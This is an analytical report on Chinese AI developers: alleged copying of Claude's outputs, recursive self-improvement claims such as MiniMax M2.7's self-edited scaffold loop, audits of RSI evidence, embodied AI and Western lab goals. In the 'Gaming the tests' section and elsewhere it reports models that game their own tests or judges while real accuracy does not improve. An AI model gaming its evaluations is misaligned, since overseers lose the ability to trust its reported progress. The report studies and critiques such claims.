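Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

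If the allegation is true, MiniMax and Moonshot, which account for about 99 percent of the alleged exchanges, wanted better coding and agent abilities enough to break a competitor's rules on a large scale. But companies copying Claude would naturally focus on what it does best, and Anthropic lists agentic reasoning, tool use and coding among Claude's most distinctive strengths. The alleged exchanges are therefore weaker evidence of the companies' overall priorities than the tasks they chose for their own training.

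DeepSeek's alleged total is also small by the standards of modern training. It equals the number of attempts in about six steps of Xiaomi's RL run, and each attempt usually involves far more text than a single exchange. A few well-chosen examples can still help a model, so the total is not enough to determine how much DeepSeek gained.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from IP addresses, account data and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other firms that had seen the same activity supported its findings. It matched some of the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. The post includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

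It is also unclear how much the alleged copying improved the Chinese models. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gives no measurements. The company competes with all three laboratories and argues for chip export controls in the same post, so it has a reason to emphasise the effect. To test the claim, a researcher would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with Claude's outputs and one without.

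Some uses of American models are harder to classify. Z.ai, which Anthropic did not accuse, writes in *GLM-5* that it chose reasoning problems that its previous model usually failed but stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. This helps a developer identify what its model could learn next, even if it never trains on the American models' answers.

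## Systems said to improve themselves

Moonshot's use of an early K3 to speed up its own chip software is a modest case of AI helping to build AI. Other organisations have claimed more, and MiniMax calls the way it developed its M2.7 model "self-evolution". Such claims are hard to compare without a common scale, because "AI improving AI" can mean either an AI that carries out an engineer's plan or one that makes the plan.

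### The five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, the Chinese RSI road map of September 2026, contains such a scale. Its 35 authors posted it online on September 10 and revised it five days later. It has not been peer-reviewed. It is a research proposal, not a state plan. Some of its authors work at a state-backed laboratory, but it doesn't commit the government or any company to anything.

The scale ranks systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The middle column below follows the summary in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). For Levels 1 to 4, the right-hand column gives the main decision that people still make at that level but not at the next.

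| Level | What the AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | What is wrong with the model and how to fix it |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and chooses how to fix them | What the model should learn next |
| 3 | Chooses what it learns next | How the model adapts after release |
| 4 | Chooses how it adapts after release | How the improvement process works |
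| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | Can include objectives, protected tests, access to resources and vetoes on releases |

A hypothetical coding model often fails at database work. At Level 1, engineers notice the problem and tell the AI to write database exercises for the next round of training. At Level 2, the AI reads its own failed attempts, finds the problem and chooses between more exercises and a change to its scaffold. At Level 3, it decides to work on databases before another skill, such as graphics. At Level 4, it also decides what to learn from its customers' work after release. At Level 5, it might conclude that its whole method of choosing exercises is poor and replace it.

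The study classifies 491 existing papers, placing 75.4 percent (about 370) at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent (29) at Level 5, the highest. The remaining 92 or so are at Levels 3 and 4. A paper reaches Level 5 if its system can change its own improvement process, even if the changes achieve little. The study treats sustained gains across several generations of models as an open problem.

They also concede, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, that RSI could require enormous computing power and that people may have to supervise it to make sure each round brings a real gain. If building and testing a successor costs more than the successor is worth, the process is pointless. Developers also need a reliable way to tell a more capable system from one that has learned to exploit its tests. Like DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the authors favour coding because it is easy to check. Feedback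 in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

Kayla Blomquist, co-founder of the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Live Science that the paper is not a practical road map, though it could help developers and policymakers understand the risks. She also doubts its title, because if people hand over responsibility gradually, there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

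### MiniMax M2.7

MiniMax released M2.7 on March 18, 2026. The company said the model could handle about 30 to 50 percent of the work in certain research and development settings, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The figure depends heavily on which settings MiniMax chose and how it measured the work.

During development, MiniMax let the model update its own memory and build dozens of "skills" for reinforcement learning experiments. It also let the model adjust its learning process in response to the results. The company gives more detail about a separate task, in which an internal version of M2.7 had to improve a model's programming within one of MiniMax's scaffolds. M2.7 repeated the following loop more than 100 times without human help:

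1. Study the records of failed attempts.
2. Plan a change.
3. Edit the scaffold's code.
4. Run the tests.
5. Compare the results.
6. Keep the change or undo it.

The improvements M2.7 found were ordinary engineering. It searched for better sampling settings, which control how random and repetitive a model's output is. It wrote more specific working instructions, such as to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it in one, and added a check for agents stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30 percent improvement on its internal evaluation sets. None of these changes altered the model's trained parameters, so the gain came from the software and settings around the model.

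MiniMax's staff still chose the goal of the scaffold task, and the company supplied the scaffold and the evaluation sets. MiniMax expects future systems to handle data, training and evaluation without human involvement, which implies that people still took part in those stages in March. The scaffold task belongs at Level 2 because M2.7 diagnosed failures and chose the fixes to meet a goal that people had set. The remark that M2.7 improved its own learning process might justify a higher level, but it is too vague to grade.

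Some of the 30 percent gain may also be luck, if MiniMax measured it on the same tests that M2.7 used to choose its changes. M2.7 kept or undid changes according to test results, and always keeping the highest score sometimes means keeping a change that did nothing. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 200 tasks, and 100 successive changes to its scaffold have no effect. The average score would be 50 percent, but the best of the 100 scores would typically be about 59 percent, an apparent improvement of 18 percent. On new tasks, the agent would again score about 50 percent.

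M2.7's result on MLE Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions, avoids part of this problem because the tasks are not MiniMax's own. The model won medals in 66.6 percent of them, behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. (The figure must be an average over several attempts, since no whole number out of 22 gives 66.6 percent.) The result suggests that M2.7 can do useful machine learning work, which it would need to do to help build a successor, but it does not measure whether the successor would be better at the same work.

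For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another developer's open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated AI's independence in 11 kinds of research and development work on their own five-level scale. At Level 3, AI manages routine work but people approve the important decisions. At Level 4, it plans and carries out work within goals that people have set, and only at Level 5 does it choose research goals itself. The ratings ranged from 2 to 4. They are the contributors' opinions of their own project, but they show how a single figure for the whole process, such as MiniMax's 30 to 50 percent, can hide large differences between tasks.

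### The 80 percent of new code

MiniMax had already said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its newly committed code. Programmers commit code when they save a change to a project's shared record, so the figure leaves out older code that people wrote.

AI can write a large share of the code for a research project but speed up the research by much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent coding. If AI removes 80 percent of the coding time, the project still takes 76 days, making it about 1.3 times as fast. The time saved is smaller if engineers have to check the AI's code. The other 70 days go to activities such as choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting results, which MiniMax's figure does not cover.

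The figure also fits more than one level. If engineers specified every change, the work belongs at Level 1 even though AI wrote 100 percent of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes delegating a growing share of development to AI, and says the company has not reached RSI.

### Automated research on models

In 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute described a loop that goes beyond editing a scaffold. The institute feeds records of its agents' work back into training, so what an agent did on one task can change the model behind later agents. In principle this could make the system better at improving itself, because a model that learns from records of successful research might do better research in the next round and so produce better training material. Z.ai's plan to train each GLM model in environments built by the previous one depends on the same idea.

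Engineers can usually undo a bad scaffold edit by restoring the old file, but a mistaken record that enters the loop's training data affects the model's parameters, where it is much harder to find. The quality of the loop therefore depends on how the institute decides which records are good enough to use. The system is at Level 1 or 2 if people make that decision, and could be at Level 3 if the AI does.

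The institute claims that AI produced more than 100 new network architectures in two days. An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network, which researchers normally choose before they train it. To produce one every 29 minutes or less, the system presumably trained small networks, or many at once. A design that works well in a small network may lose its advantage in a frontier model. The total also depends on how different a design has to be to count as new.

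Even 100 useful architectures would not show that the search method had improved, because a system that proposes thousands of designs by the same fixed rule and keeps the best ones could produce a similar list. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that research agents can make training and running models more efficient without making the research process more efficient. It finds that it is still unclear whether improvement loops can speed up frontier AI research.

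Live Science describes an experiment from earlier in 2026 that dealt more directly with a model's training. Over four rounds, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters by testing different training techniques and using the results to adjust its next experiments. The model's benchmark performance rose modestly.

Live Science does not identify the system's developer, so the experiment is evidence about what such systems can do, but not about Chinese work specifically. Choosing the training techniques fits Level 2. The changes of approach between rounds resemble Level 5 on a small scale, but four rounds allow only three comparisons of consecutive gains, too few to establish a trend.

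### A better product or a better improver

All of these cases could produce a better model or tool. Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to get better at making improvements. The difference is easiest to see in the gains from each round.

In the invented example below, three companies run four rounds of improvement with the same computing power in each round. The figures are points on a test.

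| Round | Company A: gain (total) | Company B: gain (total) | Company C: gain (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (4) | 4 (4) | 4 (4) |
| 2 | 2 (6) | 4 (8) | 5 (9) |
| 3 | 1 (7) | 4 (12) | 6 (15) |
| 4 | 0.5 (7.5) | 4 (16) | 7 (22) |

Company A's product improves in every round, but each gain is half the previous one. However long the company continues, the total approaches a limit:

4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − ½) = 8

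After four rounds, Company A has gained 7.5 of the 8 points it can ever gain. A recursive process should look more like B or C, with gains that hold steady or grow for the same computing power.

The pattern is still only a clue, because the easy problems are usually solved first. Suppose an old improver raises a model's score from 60 to 64, and a new improver then raises it from 64 to 66. The gain has fallen from 4 points to 2, but the new improver is still better if it could have raised the original model from 60 to 66 with the same budget. Conversely, a company that doubles its computing power in each round can report rising gains with an improver that never changes.

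A swap test, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls it, avoids both mistakes. It gives the old and new improvers the same starting model and the same budget, then compares what they produce.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, build the same comparison into a formal definition. They wrote it for robots, but most of it applies equally well to software. They describe a system after *k* rounds by its model parameters Θ, its scaffold H, its improvement procedure Φ and its store of experience D. The next version is

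(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

The procedure Φ appears on both sides because it can change itself. A change to Φ counts as an improvement only if Φₖ produces a higher-scoring system than the earlier Φₖ₋₁ when both start from the same system and experience, with the same budget. The gain must also hold across several tasks, on tests that Φ cannot read, train on or alter.

Zhou and colleagues also have a Level 5, which is much harder to reach than Level 5 in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It requires independent evidence that improvement becomes more effective over successive rounds, and they find no robot system that has demonstrated this. The 29 papers at the top of the scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans* would need such evidence to qualify. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, MiniMax's scaffold task mainly changed H. If M2.7 had then worked inside the scaffold it was improving,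 Φ would have changed too, and a swap test could have measured whether the change helped.

An agent can also become faster at finding solutions without being able to solve anything new. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows this with small programs made of seven logic gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such programs. Search software that tries them one after another needs 1,094 checks on average to find the right one. If it remembers every failed test and skips programs that would fail the same test, it needs about ten. Both methods can find the same 2,187 programs. If the software may change only the four gates nearest the inputs, it can reach only 3⁴ = 81 programs, however well it searches.

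Lu's experiment used fixed search rules and no neural network, so it does not predict how fast real systems will improve. It does raise the possibility that M2.7's 30 percent gain came entirely from better sampling settings and a check for loops, which may have helped the model find solutions that were already within its reach.

A few experiments have come closer to measuring the improver, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes three with different outcomes. In the most encouraging, a coding agent's gains faded quickly when a fixed agent made every change but continued when improved agents modified themselves. This is the difference between Company A and Company B. In another study, a system scored 0.780 when an evolved agent ran its outer loop and 0.782 when a human-designed driver did. The researchers had only three runs of each and called the result inconclusive.

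The third experiment concerned MASS, a model that proposes, carries out and judges workflows for groups of agents. The same base model ran workflows from two generations, which removed one advantage the newer generation might have had, and the newer workflows won 64 percent of the comparisons. But each generation had used its own model and judge to search for its workflows, so the result is stronger evidence of better workflows than of a better method of finding them.

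### Objections and replies

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to think AI would start generating better and better AIs by itself. He pointed out that self-improving programs are decades old. Evolutionary computation, for example, keeps the best of many variants and makes new ones from them. He sees the research needed to build a more powerful successor as the harder task. He added that a system can improve itself recursively only if it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

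Bentley's point about older methods is good and applies to most of the cases here. A program that never changes its rule for selecting variants can make better products for a long time without getting better at improving them. His hardware requirement is stricter than necessary, because a system could use a fixed set of chips more efficiently, as Z.ai's agent reportedly did. But software can get only so much out of a given chip, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best ones, so hardware is still likely to limit how far any such process goes.

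The other main objections concern evidence. In an October 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues at two American universities examined 114 research papers, 90 of which described their own systems as RSI. The audit separates five claims that papers often treat as one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The product is better | Tests on tasks that played no part in development, with an independent grader | A higher score on the tests that guided development |
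| Gains build up over rounds | The same outside test after every round | An outside test only at the end |
| The process works repeatedly | At least two complete reruns from the start | Several tests of one finished system |
| The improver is better | A swap test | A better final product, or an improver that is able to change |
| The improver's gains grow | Repeated swap tests, with total costs | A few successful rounds |

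#### Gaming the tests

Other models besides Xiaomi's have also gamed their tests. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the model's accuracy on a hidden test did not change. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

Hidden test tasks are the obvious remedy, and 60 percent of the 90 RSI papers report results on tasks that the researchers had not used to choose between versions. The share was 45 percent in a smaller random sample that a person coded independently. Hidden tasks are not enough if the grader has the same faults as the judge used during development. Stricter rules for accepting changes can also help. Chen and colleagues describe a method called REUSE that cut the share of falsely accepted changes from as much as 20.7 percent to zero in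 its developers' experiments.

Asking an AI judge the same question many times does less to correct its errors than it may seem, because a judge that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it in the same way every time. Lu proves that a majority vote over N checks is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−N/18), which is under 5 percent for 55 checks, if the checker is right at least two-thirds of the time and its errors are independent. Repeated misunderstandings are not independent errors, so the guarantee does not apply.

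#### Selective reporting

A laboratory could run a loop ten times and publish only the best run. Reruns guard against this, but only about 20 of the 90 RSI papers (22 percent) report outside tests of two or more runs. The share in the human-coded sample was 14 percent.

Cost is a fair reason for not repeating some experiments. Two more runs of the reinforcement learning stage for Xiaomi's larger model, for example, would have cost more than $5 million. Cost is a weaker reason for M2.7's scaffold task, because changing the scaffold required no retraining. MiniMax would have had to pay for another 100 or so rounds of tests, which should cost far less than retraining a model.

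#### Missing controls

In the audit, 26 papers claim a better improver, and 23 of those report some related comparison. Most of the comparisons favour the new process, but only four papers compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. The other 22 don't show whether the improver got better or just had a better system to work on.

Chen and colleagues do not accept a comparison between a changing improver and a frozen one as sufficient proof either. The coding-agent result is therefore not conclusive, though it is still a reason to think that letting the improver change can help. They also ask what the same computing power would have achieved without recursion, for example if the original system had made more attempts and kept the best. Without a comparison of this kind, the Shanghai institute's figure of 100 architectures is not very informative.

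The low percentages are evidence of how researchers report their work, but they do not show that the claims are false. A paper that claims only a better product does not need a swap test. The audit covers research papers, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often company announcements are true.

### Which results outsiders have reproduced

No independent reproduction has been confirmed for any of the four main results: MiniMax's 100 rounds, its figure of 80 percent of new code written by AI, the Shanghai institute's architectures and A-Evolve-Training's four rounds. The MiniMax figures and the architecture count come from the developers themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat the M2.7 run exactly without MiniMax's scaffold and evaluation sets, or check the share of AI-written code without the company's records.

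The architectures should be the easiest result to check. A laboratory with the designs could train several of them at two or three sizes, alongside a standard architecture with the same data and computing power, and see whether any advantage persists as the networks grow. Testing the loop that produced the designs would also require the agents and their training records.

M2.7 is easier to examine than the process behind it, because MiniMax has put the model on Hugging Face. An outside group could repeat the machine learning competitions. It could also run its own swap test, in which M2.7 and an older open-weight model would each improve the same public scaffold with the same budget. The group would then test both resulting versions on tasks that neither model had seen.

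## The case for reaching general AI through robots and the physical world

MiniMax's M2.7 and the Shanghai institute's agents learn entirely inside a computer. Many senior Chinese scientists doubt that such systems can reach general intelligence, because the systems never handle the things they reason about. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of this view from about a dozen researchers. A language model learns from what people have written about the world, which is incomplete and sometimes wrong. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a language model learns it mainly from the words that appear around it.

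Supporters expect an AI with a body to invent fewer facts because feedback from the physical world would correct its errors. They also expect it to have an almost unlimited supply of new data. Networked robots could also share what each one learned.

The argument is less distinctive when its supporters define embodiment broadly. Many Chinese researchers include virtual environments in the definition, and so does a 2024 plan from Beijing's Haidian district. By that definition, a coding agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries again already has some of the interaction the theory requires. The stronger claim is that software and simulation cannot replace physical experience.

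### Zhang Peng's loop

Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, described how a robot's experience could improve its model in an interview that Qian quotes. For a robot putting a cup on a shelf, his loop would work roughly like this:

1. A multimodal model takes in the camera images and the instruction, and recognises the cup and the shelf.
2. A world model predicts what different movements would do, for example that a wet cup will slip if the robot grips it by the rim.
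3. The robot makes the movement with the best predicted result.
4. The cup reaches the shelf or falls. The result becomes a training signal, and the model changes before the next attempt.

Zhang wants the last step to happen immediately. That would require continual learning, which DeepSeek's Liang still treats as a future step.

Physical practice is also slow. Xiaomi's coding model made about 25,000 attempts in each training step. If a robot needed two minutes per attempt, 100 robots would take more than eight hours to match that, and someone would have to reset the objects they handled. Qian accepts that this loop would be far slower than one made only of software.

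Zhang has also described a route to AGI that does not involve robots. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he lists five levels: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He places today's models around the middle of the third level and says Z.ai has recently focused on coding. TechNode's list of the four priorities that his co-founder Tang Jie set in July 2026 does not include robots either. The loop is therefore better evidence of what interests Z.ai's leaders than of the company's current plan.

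### Where the scientists disagree

Qian finds versions of the same loop among founders, academics and scientists close to the state. They agree that physical interaction matters but disagree about when it matters and what should happen to large language models.

| Scientist | Role of the physical world | Role of large models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | Last of three stages of interaction | The first stage, in which models interact with people |
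| Andrew Yao, Turing Award winner | Needed for AI to understand physical reality | Remain the core of everything that follows |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Final stage of AGI development | General models combined with specialist ones |
| Zhu Song-chun, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | A place to learn human abilities and values | Not enough, even with more data and computing power |
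| Wang Zhongyuan, director of BAAI | Interaction with people is a key ability for AGI | Need a general world model |
| Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI | A source of more data | Their training method can cover every kind of data |

Zhang Bo's second stage, between conversation and robots, has AI agents interact with a virtual world. A laboratory could follow his route for years by building language models and computer agents, as most Chinese companies do. Zhou also places robots late in his sequence. Yao's position fits even more easily with ordinary model development, because he expects advances in robotics to depend on large models.

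In an interview summarised in Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), Zhu disagrees most sharply, rejecting the idea that general AI is simply big data, big computing power and large models. He proposes "small data, big tasks", in which an agent should learn from few examples, act on its own values and notice what needs doing without being told. Zhu's Tong Test, which draws on developmental tests for infants, assesses an AI's values as well as its abilities.

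BAAI's two leaders emphasise different things. Huang says in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* that the path to AGI has already been found, and that it is to train a model to predict the next token, the method that produced today's language models. BAAI extended this method to images and video with its Emu3 model, then to robot actions. Huang says the resulting model matched specialised robot models on CALVIN, a test of long manipulation tasks.

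Huang also thinks AGI already exists to some extent, if it means performing a wide variety of tasks as people do, without requiring self-awareness. If he is right, AGI in that sense does not require a body, since current language models have none. He still wants far more physical data, including measurements of materials and molecules, but laboratory instruments could collect much of this data without a robot.

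In June 2026 BAAI released Physis-v0.1, a general world model, and RoboBrain Orca, a robot "brain" that centres on predicting physical states. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that Wang called the lack of a general world model the core bottleneck. He also conceded that robots still adapt poorly to new settings and struggle with multiple tasks.

The chairman of QCraft, a self-driving company, made a similar judgement in the newspaper, saying that AI had almost entered the AGI era in the digital world but that its driving was still far below human level. This helps the case for more physical training, but it also suggests that digital AI can advance a long way without it.

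### Robot models from Alibaba and Ant Group

In February 2026, Alibaba released RynnBrain, a family of open models for robots. The models are designed to understand a scene from the robot's viewpoint, locate objects in space and time, and handle physical reasoning and planning (*RynnBrain*, 2026). *RynnBrain* (2026) reports strong results on 28 benchmarks and gives "general embodied intelligence" as the long-term aim. By July, *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) had added controlled tests on three types of real robot.

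Ant Group has published more about its data. Its LingBot-VLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into a robot's movements. In January, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reported that the model's success rates rose steadily as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

For the second version, Wu, Wang and colleagues (*From Foundation to Application*, 2026) collected about 90,000 hours of data from 20 types of robot and kept 50,000. They discarded recordings with jerky movements and those in which the robot stayed nearly still more than 95 percent of the time. Human annotators removed others in which the video did not match the robot's recorded position. The team also added 10,000 hours of first-person video, from which software estimated people's hand movements.

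To train one model on such different machines, Wu and colleagues describe every robot with the same list of 55 numbers. These include 14 for arm joints, 12 for hand joints and three for moving around. If a robot lacks a part, the entries for that part are padding. The model also learns to predict how the scene will change, using one model that interprets video and another that estimates depth.

LingBot-VLA 2.0 therefore perceives, predicts and acts, which is a version of the first three steps in Zhang's loop. But its main training uses recordings, so the results of its own actions do not immediately change the model. The gain measured from 3,000 to 20,000 hours also came from adding recordings, so it provides little evidence about feedback.

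In an outside test in October, *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated a released version of LingBot-VLA 2.0 and another that the paper's researchers had adapted on three Nvidia H200 chips. Both relied on Ant's original training, which the researchers did not repeat, so the test did not settle how much the larger dataset helped. The researchers concluded that the benefits of the model's design depend on the data and on how developers train the model.

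No confirmed result shows how much of a robot's improvement comes from physical feedback. A fair test would give one robot 1,000 more hours of human demonstrations and an identical robot 1,000 hours of its own attempts and their results, then compare the two on unfamiliar tasks. Some Chinese start-ups are working on the second approach. Qian says Spirit AI and X Square Robot, for example, are developing models that learn through physical reinforcement learning.

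### Robot training centres

Text for language models was already on the internet, but someone has to produce most robot data. Local governments have set up dozens of training centres to do this, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which relays an investigation by the news site Rest of World. A Shanghai robotics start-up that runs one of the centres reportedly employs hundreds of young workers, who spend their days in virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons.

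There is no reliable national total for the data these centres have collected. A state-backed humanoid robot centre in Shanghai aimed for 10 million physical data entries by the end of 2025, but the length of an entry is unclear. If each lasted five seconds, the target would equal about 14,000 hours, less than Ant used for its first model. At 30 seconds each, it would equal about 83,000 hours. In March 2025 the robot maker AgiBot and its partners founded a centre in Wuhan that they intended to be the country's largest.

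The centres are also customers of the robot industry. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Training centres and research laboratories were among the main users, along with logistics and manufacturing companies, so production figures are a poor measure of how many humanoids do ordinary jobs.

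When a worker guides a robot's arm, the robot records only what people already know how to do. Alibaba's Eddie Wu sees the same limit in text. Qian reports that robots in some centres also collect data while acting on their own. This is closer to Zhang's loop, since a robot could discover a grip that no operator had shown it.

### Why the idea took hold in China

Qian argues that limited computing power, a strong manufacturing base and sincere belief in this route have reinforced one another. If AI that writes code and runs experiments is the main route to AGI, Chinese companies' shortage of chips is a central weakness. A route that depends on robots and physical data would make better use of China's strengths and allow more time for Chinese chips to improve.

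China does have a manufacturing advantage. Its makers of cars, phones and robots draw on overlapping hardware industries and can produce cheaply at scale, according to Brookings. Zhu himself came close to stating the connection with chips when he told his interviewer that China should stop following an American "narrative" in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that other countries cannot overcome.

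Chinese interest in embodied AI predates the American chip controls of 2022 by decades. Zhang Bo was working on it in the 1980s, and Tsinghua University opened a state laboratory on intelligent systems in 1988. The controls may have brought the idea more attention.

Scarce computing power is the weakest part of the explanation. DeepSeek has far fewer resources than Alibaba, yet Liang ruled out a major effort on world models and put robots last in his plan, while Alibaba is building robot models. The physical route also needs chips. Huang reports that Emu3.5 became better at predicting physical events as BAAI increased the model's size, data and computing power.

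Western work on world models is another reason to doubt that China's constraints are needed to explain the interest. Google DeepMind and World Labs, an American start-up, both build them, and Alibaba compared RynnBrain 1.1 with robot models from Nvidia and Google. Qian acknowledges the Western work but says many Chinese researchers see a world model as the brain for an embodied system, while others treat it as a separate path. This is a difference in emphasis, and companies that build similar models can hold either view.

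Coding is a harder test of this argument, because Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot have all invested heavily in coding agents, and Z.ai's plan for self-training relies on software environments. Qian answers that coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. This is reasonable, and Z.ai has some work that could serve both aims. The Hugging Face page of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, lists GLM-5V-Turbo, a model for multimodal agents, alongside its language and coding models.

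Still, the companies' choices suggest the software loop is the one they can work on now. Qian's account therefore explains senior scientists' views better than it explains the priorities of the companies building China's leading language models.

### Robots as workers and robots as a route to AGI

Some of the state's reasons for supporting robots do not depend on any theory of intelligence. In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) argue that Beijing expects AI dominance to come from systems that can operate autonomously in the physical world. They say such machines might help with a sluggish economy and an ageing population, and treat an advantage in the race to AGI as a further, theoretical benefit. Qian likewise thinks officials are mainly concerned with the shrinking workforce.

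Beijing's city plan of February 2025 fits this reading. Its goals include deploying about 10,000 embodied robots and building an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027, and officials can measure both without deciding whether any machine is generally intelligent.

But some official documents combine the two aims. Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI listed embodied intelligence among the new paths to explore. In October 2024 the National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems in stages, the highest of which is AGI. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China sees no contradiction between useful robots and AGI. They also warn that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the research may just produce better robots.

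Better robots may be all the state needs in factories. Most of China's industrial robots are fixed machines that save labour by doing one job precisely, without learning anything new. A scientist who wants AGI would gain little from thousands more of them.

The two interests are much closer in the home. A robot that helps an old person has to cope with unfamiliar rooms, fragile objects and unexpected requests, which requires much of the general ability the scientists want. Wang expects large-scale use in homes to take a long time, because robots still lack the safety, battery life and skill to handle complex surroundings.

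## Stated goals and means compared with those of Western laboratories

Z.ai and MiniMax are using software loops to pursue AI that helps build better AI. This goal is also central to the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has set a date for its next stage. Meta disagrees with this priority and wants laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving users.

The table covers only companies, because a national plan and a laboratory's goal commit different people to different things. A dash means the statements discussed here contain no answer.

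| Developer | End goal | Date | Coding and automated research | Published progress | Model weights | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits everyone | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | AI that does research under human supervision | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Top models closed, some smaller ones open | — |
| Anthropic | Safe transition to transformative AI | None for RSI; week-long tasks possible in 2027 | Claude does a growing share of development | Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D; wrote over 80% of merged code | Closed | — |
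| Google | AGI | — | Agents that improve its algorithms | Over a quarter of new code (October 2024) | Top models closed, smaller ones open | Part of $650 billion for 2026 |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | "In the next few years" | Most compute for users, not RSI | — | Llama models open | Part of $650 billion for 2026 |
| DeepSeek | AGI | None for AGI; agents are the step for 2026 | Coding agents first, later models that develop their successors | — | Open | $7.6 billion raised in first outside round |
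| Alibaba | AGI | — | AI that could eventually upgrade its own design | — | Open Qwen models | $52.4 billion over three years |
| Z.ai | AGI | — | Each model trains in environments the last one built | Agent roughly tripled output of its computing system | Open | About $3 billion for new models and self-training |
| MiniMax | AGI, according to its chief executive | — | "Self-evolution" | AI wrote 80% of newly committed code | M2.7 open | — |

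The spending column mixes budgets with money raised, because the companies disclose different figures. The $650 billion is the total that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for AI in 2026, according to Brookings.

### How Western aims differ

OpenAI has the most specific target. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher planned for March 2028 as one that would also set its own research questions. People at OpenAI currently set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

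OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid RSI desirable in itself. It also wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly.

Anthropic gives no date for RSI and describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction. In the third, AI designs its own successors and people mainly check the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second, but considers full RSI plausible if current trends continue.

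Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also wants to build AGI. An early example of its automated research is AlphaEvolve, an agent it presented in May 2025 that writes and tests algorithms. Google reported that the agent sped up one component of its Gemini models' software by 23 percent, which cut their training time by 1 percent. Such a large speedup in one component with so small an overall effect is a reason to be cautious about Z.ai's claim about its own computing system.

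Meta's goal sounds more ambitious than AGI, but its chief executive, Zuckerberg, describes it mostly in terms of products. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he promises each person an agent that works around the clock, a personal tutor, and tools for starting businesses. In September 2026 he urged laboratories to commit the "significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards RSI (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* reports that he said Meta had already made this commitment.

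The pledge limits only research's share of computing power, so it may not limit research very much. Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing power for customers and 40 for research. If it doubles the total and gives 70 percent to customers, research still grows to 60 units. Meta also expects the technology to arrive anyway. Alexandr Wang, who leads its superintelligence laboratory, repeated the call in November while warning that AI could soon automate its own research, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

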